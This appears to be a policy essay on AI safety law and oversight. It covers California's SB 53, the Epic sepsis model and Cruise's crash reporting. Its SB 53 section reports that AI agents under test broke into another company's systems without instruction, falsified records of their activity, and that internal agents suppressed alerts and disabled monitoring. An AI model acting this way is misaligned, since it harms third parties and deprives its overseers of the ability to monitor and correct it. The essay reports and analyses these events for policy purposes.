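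The threshold is also a poor indicator of danger. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so a model can become more dangerous without using more computation. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and this objection also applies to SB 53. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can also designate models below its threshold.

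California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify them. A definition based on test results would follow capability more closely, but a developer might not learn that the law covered its model until after training it. A simpler first step would be to make large developers publish the total training compute for each model, counted as the statute requires.

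### Who learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. The break-in was the first serious test of the duty to report incidents, and much of the reporting took place outside SB 53.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, having already told law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that, as of 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI told Bloomberg, in a statement relayed by KQED, that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

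| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement, then the public | None under SB 53, which places duties only on developers of frontier models |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | None under SB 53 |
| Not public | OpenAI told law enforcement and other authorities | Not public |
| Not public | Any notice from OpenAI to the EU's AI Office | Article 55 of the AI Act, if the incident counts as serious |
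| 26 August | OpenAI published a fuller report | None under SB 53 |

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident to them. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

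1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

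Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no reported damage comes close to $1 billion, so the first three do not apply. The fourth is arguable. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads this as excluding the test that OpenAI was running. But that test measured the models' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive OpenAI. An independent report by METR later found that the models had falsified some records of their own activity. Whether this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement, since the statute does not explain the phrase. Snow gave his view before METR's report came out in late August. A spokesperson for the emergency services office defended the narrow reading afterwards, telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

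A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It is not public whether the company also filed a report with the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the emergency services office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

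The European record is no clearer. No public document shows when OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, so outsiders cannot check the complaint that EU officials learned of it from a company blog. OpenAI did file a report about a separate incident, in which its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but declined to say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay, as Article 55 requires.

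SB 53's definition covers only incidents involving injury, enormous damage or particularly alarming deception. Aviation and medicine learn a great deal from near misses, and the Hugging Face intrusion was worse than a near miss because it harmed another company. California could add a fifth category for any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, including during a test. The state would receive more reports, many of them minor, and would need staff who could sort them. The extra work seems reasonable because the state would no longer depend on the victim to discover the intrusion.

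METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it. Mission Local reports that they examined just 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it responded. Their work therefore provides good evidence about what the models did but little about whether the company acted responsibly.

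### Employees who speak up

The state does not conduct routine inspections, so it relies heavily on employees to report violations. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a concern if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the law. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. If the employee shows in court that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

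Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reports that late amendments narrowed it to exclude thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. An engineer on a product team who noticed that colleagues had skipped a promised safety test might not qualify for protection.

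However, that engineer still has some protection. SB 53 preserves California's general whistleblower law, under which any employee may report a suspected violation of law to the authorities. Skipping a test that the company's framework promises would be such a violation. The published framework therefore gives ordinary employees something definite to report, but only if the company made a definite promise in it. Contractors who do much of the same work may have no comparable protection. From 2027, the attorney general will publish anonymised information each year on reports from covered employees, which should give the first indication of whether anyone uses these rules.

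### Investigations, a lawsuit and OpenAI's change of position

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". By then other states had become involved. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office announced that 15 states were demanding information about the intrusion (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

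Later that month, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Stricter duties would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request could be useful even if it was self-interested. In November, Ziosi and co-authors still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve.

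California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

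OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Those disclosures support his first point but do not address the allegation about the undisclosed incidents, which a court has yet to examine.

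According to Xinhua, the suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and carries a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, but its ban on misleading statements covers only those about catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and the state would have to overcome a defence of good faith. The Unfair Competition Law has fewer such limits and also allows the state to seek court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits.

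No company seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The law may still have helped indirectly, since investigators can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. But the state's most serious action against a frontier developer so far relies mainly on powers it had before SB 53.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Mandatory annual audits might have exposed weak controls earlier. But unless the law had also guaranteed auditors access, the audits might have been as limited as the investigation that OpenAI permitted.

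### New York's RAISE Act and federal pre-emption

New York legislators passed their own bill for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, in 2025. That September, the San Francisco Public Press found it stricter than SB 53 in several ways. It required companies to report hacking incidents that had only the potential for serious harm, while California had narrowed the duty to cases of physical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have been reportable under the New York rule, even though nobody was hurt. The bill also covered models derived from the most advanced ones and kept heavier fines. The Public Press examined the bill as legislators first passed it, and the final terms may be closer to California's, since Ziosi and co-authors describe the New York framework, along with one in Illinois, as inspired by SB 53.

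A federal law could displace all of these. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts, or overrides, it. In late 2025, supporters of pre-emption pursued it through a clause in the annual defence bill and an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission, the national telecoms regulator. Thirty-six state attorneys general opposed the clause (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and California Attorney General Bonta and 23 colleagues objected to the inquiry (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

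The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local reported on the incident in September 2026. That autumn, companies began adopting a national safety framework that Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes as self-regulatory. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that regulation belongs at the federal level and called for a new national institute to do it.

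SB 53 already allows for a federal reporting system. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule on incident reports if it is at least roughly as strict as California's, even if the reports go only to the federal government. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead of filing with the state. If it fails to comply with that rule, it violates SB 53 and California can sue.

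## Monitoring after deployment: a sepsis warning model in US hospitals

California relies on developers to report incidents, but a prediction model in a hospital can fail without causing a recognizable incident. If the model gives a low score to a patient who then becomes gravely ill, the chart shows only that the patient got worse. The hospital learns of the error only if someone compares the model's scores with patients' outcomes. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model for about three years before independent researchers published a large comparison.

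Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. It is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model scored each patient from 0 to 100, and staff got an alert if the score reached a threshold the hospital had set.

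Epic disclosed little about the model. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a penalised logistic regression (roughly, a weighted sum of facts about the patient) that Epic developed and validated on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The model was proprietary, so outsiders could not examine how Epic reached those figures.

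### The 2021 test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than Epic's figures were. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model identified 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

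In 1,000 hospital stays, those rates mean the following:

- About 66 patients had sepsis (7%, rounded up).
- The model flagged about 180 patients.
- About 22 of the flagged patients had sepsis.
- The model missed the other 44 or so.

Doctors had already treated most of those 22 patients in time. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients, the model flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics, or about five in every 1,000 hospital stays. Staff would have had to check about 180 alerts to help those five.

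Part of the gap between the two AUCs comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospital staff enter for payment. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that a definition based on billing codes alone was "imprecise". A billing code records that a patient had sepsis during the stay, but it is a poor guide to when the sepsis began, and a warning is useful only before then.

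The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise because of that suspicion. This would look like accuracy in a test against billing codes, but the doctor would learn nothing new from the alert.

Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it, and that each must choose its own balance between missed cases and false alarms. This is a reasonable point about the alerts, because a lower threshold would have caught more patients but also caused more false alarms. It does not explain the low AUC, which does not depend on the threshold a hospital picks.

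### Other hospitals and a revised model

Later tests showed that one hospital's result did not generalize to others. A study covered in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* found that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, where it identified only 14.7% of sepsis cases and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC across published tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

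Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and a hospital can have it adjusted using data from its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Almost four years after the release, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) published the first outside test at several health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had adopted the new version, and kept the old one running in the background on the same patients.

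The new version was better on every measure and at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, so this time the results supported Epic's own figures. The researchers found no sign that age, sex, race or ethnicity independently affected its accuracy. But the results varied widely between sites. The next table converts the published rates into numbers per 1,000 encounters, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

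| Health system | Score that catches 60% | Patients with sepsis | Patients flagged | Rightly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 189 | 25 | 16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 148 | 38 | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 37 | 35 | 84 | 21 | 14 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 35 | 18 | 54 | 11 | 7 |

A hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss many more patients than the table shows. The table also leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores for them. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed cases, the model gave a usable warning for about 42% of Michigan's sepsis patients, not 60%.

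The model's measured performance also depends on what counts as a correct alert. In the table, an alert is correct if sepsis develops at any time later in the stay. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that if sepsis has to develop within 12 hours, staff would need to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Both figures describe the model accurately, but the 12-hour figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now.

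According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. So the 2021 result is out of date as a judgement of Epic's current product, but many hospitals were still scoring patients with the model it described. The 2026 study did not measure whether either version saves lives.

### What a hospital has to record and compare

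Monitoring starts with a log of every score the model produces. The hospital needs to record the time, the model version, the threshold then in force and the input data, including any missing values. It also needs to record whether an alert appeared, who received it and what they did next. The log has to include patients who never triggered an alert, because otherwise the hospital can't count the sepsis cases the model missed.

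Records of what people did after an automated result can show how much human review changes the outcome. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because the Medicare agency kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them.

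The next step is to match each score to an outcome. Wong, Currey and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition. A patient met it if a doctor had ordered both a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function had worsened by a set amount at around the same time. The researchers then discarded every score from after the onset of sepsis. A hospital that keeps those scores will credit its model with predicting sepsis that had already begun.

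Once the hospital has matched scores with outcomes, it can look for drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in how those data relate to the outcome. Some drift can be detected from the inputs alone. For example, if a laboratory changes its equipment and white-cell counts stop reaching the model, a weekly count of missing values will reveal the problem before any patient's outcome is known.

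Other drift appears only in the results. If the model flags 400 patients a month at a hospital and 25% of them normally turn out to have sepsis, the hospital would expect 100 correct flags a month, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 8.7. A common rule is to investigate when a result falls more than three standard deviations below normal, which here means fewer than 74 correct flags. If the true share of flagged patients with sepsis dropped to 15%, the hospital would have about a 97% chance of noticing in the first month.

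A small hospital with 40 flagged patients a month would expect 10 correct flags, and the same rule would trigger an investigation only if one or none were correct. After the same drop to 15%, that would happen in about one month out of eighty, so the hospital could follow its monitoring plan perfectly and still have little chance of detecting the drop in any given month. It would do better to pool its figures with similar hospitals or to look at a whole year at once.

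The share of correct flags can fall noticeably even if the model has not got worse. This share is the positive predictive value in Chouldechova's equation, so it also depends on the base rate, which here is how common sepsis is. At Emory, the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 6% of the others. If 3.5% of patients had sepsis, about 27% of flags would be right. If sepsis became half as common, that figure would fall to about 15% with the same model. The hospital should therefore also track missed cases, and find out what has changed before concluding that the model has got worse.

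### Switching the model off

A monitoring plan needs to state in advance what will trigger action, because staff can otherwise keep finding reasons to wait. For example, a hospital might commit to starting a review within five working days if correct flags drop below 74, and to stopping the alerts if the model catches fewer than 40% of sepsis cases for two months running. The plan should also name who can stop the alerts, such as the doctor in charge of clinical software, and a deputy for nights and weekends.

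In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI switched off Epic's sepsis alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. The model was producing spurious alerts because COVID-19 had filled the wards with patients whose fevers came from the virus. The committee could act quickly because it already existed and had the authority to turn the alerts off.

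Switching off a model also carries risk. By 2023 the four health systems in the later study relied so heavily on their sepsis alerts that they could not silence them to compare the two versions fairly. A hospital in that position needs a substitute ready, such as regular screening by nurses. Otherwise, the person with the authority to switch off the model may not dare to do so.

### Late outcomes and outcomes the alert changes

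The matching step is difficult because outcomes take time to appear. Patients with sepsis in the 2026 study typically stayed in hospital for between six and eleven days, and someone flagged on the last day of March may not develop sepsis until April. If the hospital counts March's results on 1 April, some correct alerts will look false. If it waits for discharge, billing codes and deaths within 30 days, it won't review March's results until May, and a faulty model will have been in use for two more months.

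An alert can also prompt treatment that changes the outcome used to judge whether the alert was correct. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 25 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment, and treatment prevents it in ten of them. The records will show 15 correct alerts and 85 false ones. A monitoring team that looked only at these figures might switch off the model because successful treatment had made some of its correct alerts look false.

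The alert can also make the model look more accurate than it is. It may prompt a cautious doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the definition of sepsis. A patient whose organs were failing for another reason could then count as a sepsis case, and the alert as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They point out that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, and that it replaced a similar alert. This makes a large distortion unlikely at their sites, but a hospital installing its first sepsis alert would not have the same evidence.

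The definition also leaves out any patient with sepsis who was never treated, because it requires cultures and antibiotics. These are the cases a hospital would most want to know about, since both the model and the doctors missed them. Doctors could find some of them by reading a random sample of charts without knowing the model's scores, although that takes many hours of skilled work. To measure the effect of the alerts, a hospital could run a new model silently for a few months before switching them on, or introduce them on a few wards at a time. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would give a clearer answer, but it is hard to justify once staff believe that the alerts help.

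### What the FDA requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts decision support that lets doctors review the reasons for a recommendation themselves. In 2022 guidance, the FDA treated sepsis alarm software as a device. Epic had released its first model years earlier without FDA review. Nonalgorithmic notes that many prediction tools inside records software still fall outside the agency's device reviews.

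For software that it does review, the FDA allows a developer to file a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes the developer expects to make to the model, how it will test each one and what harm each could do. If the FDA approves the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for a sepsis model might permit retraining once a year, as long as the new version catches at least as many cases as the old one in every age group. Such a plan suits a model that each hospital adjusts to its own patients, and it commits the developer to a pass mark before the developer knows the test results.

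The FDA's adverse-event reporting system covers harm after a device goes on sale. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and must tell the manufacturer about serious injuries. These rules work well enough when a pump stops, but poorly when a model gives a low score to a patient who then dies of sepsis, because few people will ask whether the missing warning contributed to the death. A model's error rate becomes visible only across hundreds of patients, and nobody is required to report it.

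### The end of the disclosure duty

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required developers of certified records software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offered. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of these facts, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, unsuitable uses, and a description of its training and test data. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software through a voluntary programme, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

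ONC proposed dropping these requirements in December 2025, and its final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes both the disclosures and the duty to manage risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The change takes effect on 28 December, so the duty will have lasted just under two years. ONC did scale back other parts of the proposal. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria (ONC, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*), but the final rule removes 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

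ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the disclosures' real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety.

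Those commenters had the better argument. A hospital considering Epic's first model would have benefited greatly from knowing that Epic had tested it against billing codes and that its inputs included antibiotic orders. A purchasing committee could have used these facts to ask for a better test before signing, even though no doctor on a night shift would have looked them up. ONC could have dropped the requirement to display the information on clinicians' screens and still required that buyers receive it. The rules against discrimination are no substitute, because a model that is equally inaccurate for every group can comply with them.

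### Who checks, and who should pay

Many hospitals do not check the models they use. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) used a 2023 national survey in which 65% of hospitals had predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their records software. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. In ONC's analysis of the following year's survey, about four in five had tested for accuracy. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own answers, and a hospital that tested a model once before launch could truthfully say yes, so the figures are better read as an upper limit on how many hospitals monitor a model continuously.

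Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals with higher operating margins, and those that built their own models, were more likely to test them. One would expect this when each hospital pays for its own checks. The two large studies of Epic's model came from university hospitals with research staff. A small rural hospital scores its patients with the same software but doesn't have the staff to test it, or enough cases, as the example of 40 alerts showed.

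Once ONC's duties lapse, no general federal rule will require the developer of such a tool to monitor its performance in use, as EU law eventually will for high-risk systems. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into their purchase contracts and to do the monitoring themselves. A large hospital group may be able to insist on such terms, but a small hospital that already keeps all its records in Epic's software has little bargaining power.

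A sensible division would follow what each side can see and control:

| Task | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds the log into the software and lets the hospital export it | Keeps the log and records how staff responded |
| Outcomes | Supplies code for a standard definition of sepsis | Checks a sample of charts by hand |
| Drift | Compares results across all its customers and warns them of problems | Watches for local changes, such as new laboratory equipment |
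| Action | Corrects the model and tests the new version | Sets the threshold and decides when to switch off the alerts |

The developer should pay for most of this monitoring, including the hospital's cost of reading charts. It would probably raise its prices to cover the cost, but all its customers would share the increase, and monitoring would no longer depend on a hospital's profits. Paying should not give the developer control of the results, since Epic's first figures came from tests it had designed itself. Hospitals could send their totals to an independent body that publishes them by model and version. With such a record, a hospital choosing between Epic's two versions could have compared them years before February 2026.

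## Integrity in reporting: the Cruise robotaxi crash

Monitoring data protects the public only if the organisation that holds it reports it truthfully. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) largely owned, had a full video of its worst crash within hours, but left the most serious part out of two written reports to the federal government. Four authorities penalised Cruise, each under a different duty, so the case helps show what integrity, in the sense of honesty, means in law.

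The most detailed account is the law firm Quinn Emanuel's investigation report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It worked for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators.

### The crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. The driver of a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, throwing her into the next lane in front of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did, ran over her and braked to a stop. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

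Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a human driver probably could not have either. Moving off again was a separate failure. The car's sensors had lost track of the woman just before the impact, so its software classified a frontal collision as a side collision. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but instead it tried to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat this as a place to stop. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have felt the impact and investigated before driving on.

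### What Cruise knew and what it told people

The first news reports blamed Cruise and did not mention the Nissan. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct this, using a short clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. Cruise's director of systems integrity wrote in a chat channel with 77 employees that the Cruise car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at 6 a.m. in a meeting of more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28.

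The leaders decided not to correct their statement to the press. Well into the afternoon, communications staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. The public first learned of the dragging from Forbes on 6 October.

With officials, Cruise planned to play the full video and answer any questions, on the theory that the video "speaks for itself". Notes from a meeting to prepare for the federal briefing describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". Even so, staff did not bring it up at any of the main briefings on 3 October:

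| Audience | Briefing on 3 October | Did staff confirm the dragging? | When officials had the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator | 10:30 a.m.; the video failed before the dragging | No | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | 11:30 a.m.; the two sides disagree about which video staff played | No | 13 October |
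| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services | About 12:30 p.m., by phone; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video | No | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3:30 p.m.; the video played without a fault | Yes, when an official asked | Watched it at the briefing |

Cruise had less excuse for omissions in its written reports, which a bad internet connection could not interrupt. NHTSA required one report within a day of the crash and another after ten days. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the one-day report. Cruise's policy required approval from two people, including the deputy general counsel. According to the notes, she thought the movement was the biggest issue. The report went to NHTSA at 2:37 p.m. without mentioning the movement.

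For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the crash or the woman's condition. One answered no, referring only to her condition. The paralegal then filed a report stating that there were "no updates", and no lawyer reviewed it. Cruise corrected the record on 3 November, at GM's urging, with a sentence saying that the car had pulled "the individual forward". By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

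Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to hide something. However, two interviewees recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. This doesn't prove that Cruise planned to mislead the DMV, but it does show that some staff knew the DMV had missed something important and did not tell it.

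### Four penalties and the duties behind them

| Date | Authority | Consequence | Existing duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of permits for driverless operation | Not to create an unreasonable risk to the public by any act or omission |
| 20 June 2024 | CPUC | $112,500 | To send it required collision reports, and never to mislead it |
| 26 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million and at least two years of closer oversight | To describe events before, during and after a crash |
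| 14 November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Not to give investigators a false record in order to impede or influence them |

The DMV suspended the permits because of both how the car had behaved and what Cruise had left out at the 3 October meeting. It argued that the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise had not filed a written account of the crash with the DMV because it understood the department's collision form to cover only cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a deployment permit. The DMV therefore had to rely on a general power that happened to cover omissions in a meeting.

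A California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) rule forbids anyone doing business with the commission to mislead it by "an artifice or false statement of fact or law". In its *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023), the commission interpreted this to include leaving out essential facts, even without intent to mislead. It had earlier used the same rule to penalize the utility PG&E for inaccurate gas pipeline records. The penalties were $14.35 million, according to Midpage (2015), a summary of the court case that followed, although PG&E denied any intent to mislead.

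Cruise first offered to pay $75,000. In January 2024 a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission ordered it to explain why it should not pay $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the commission lacked the full details. Claims Journal (2024) reports that Cruise agreed to pay that sum, $112,500, and to supply more collision reports. The commission accepted the settlement on 20 June (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024). IoT World Today's *Cruise Fined $112,500 for Self-Driving Taxi Accident Response* calls the fine the maximum under state law. It was the maximum under the section the commission used, but the January order had also cited a section for public utilities that allows up to $100,000 for each offence. SFist (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, and that Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million.

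NHTSA announced its *Consent Order* on 30 September, according to *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash* (Chapman, 2024). The order rests on the most specific duty of the four. NHTSA's reporting form calls for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. The agency did not have to show why Cruise had left the dragging out, because an account that ends when the car first stops contains no post-crash details.

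Only the criminal charge involved intent. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California says in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" an investigation. *GM self-driving unit Cruise admits to submitting false report* (Shepardson, 2024) dates the admission to 14 November. Prosecutors can still pursue the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years.

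This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier. The law firm was still reviewing documents when it released its findings, and prosecutors may have seen more. But a company may also accept a charge to avoid a trial, and no court tested the evidence of intent, so the admission is stronger evidence that Cruise's report was false than of why it was false.

The law therefore held Cruise to three different standards of integrity. The two California agencies required it to volunteer essential facts, NHTSA required it to complete a defined account, and criminal law forbade making a false record for a particular purpose. The first standard protects regulators best, because it covers facts they do not know to ask about. It also leaves companies least certain of their obligations, because they have to judge which facts are essential. SB 53 bans false statements but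 allows a defence of good faith, which Cruise's staff would probably have raised under a similar rule.

### Do such rules make companies honest?

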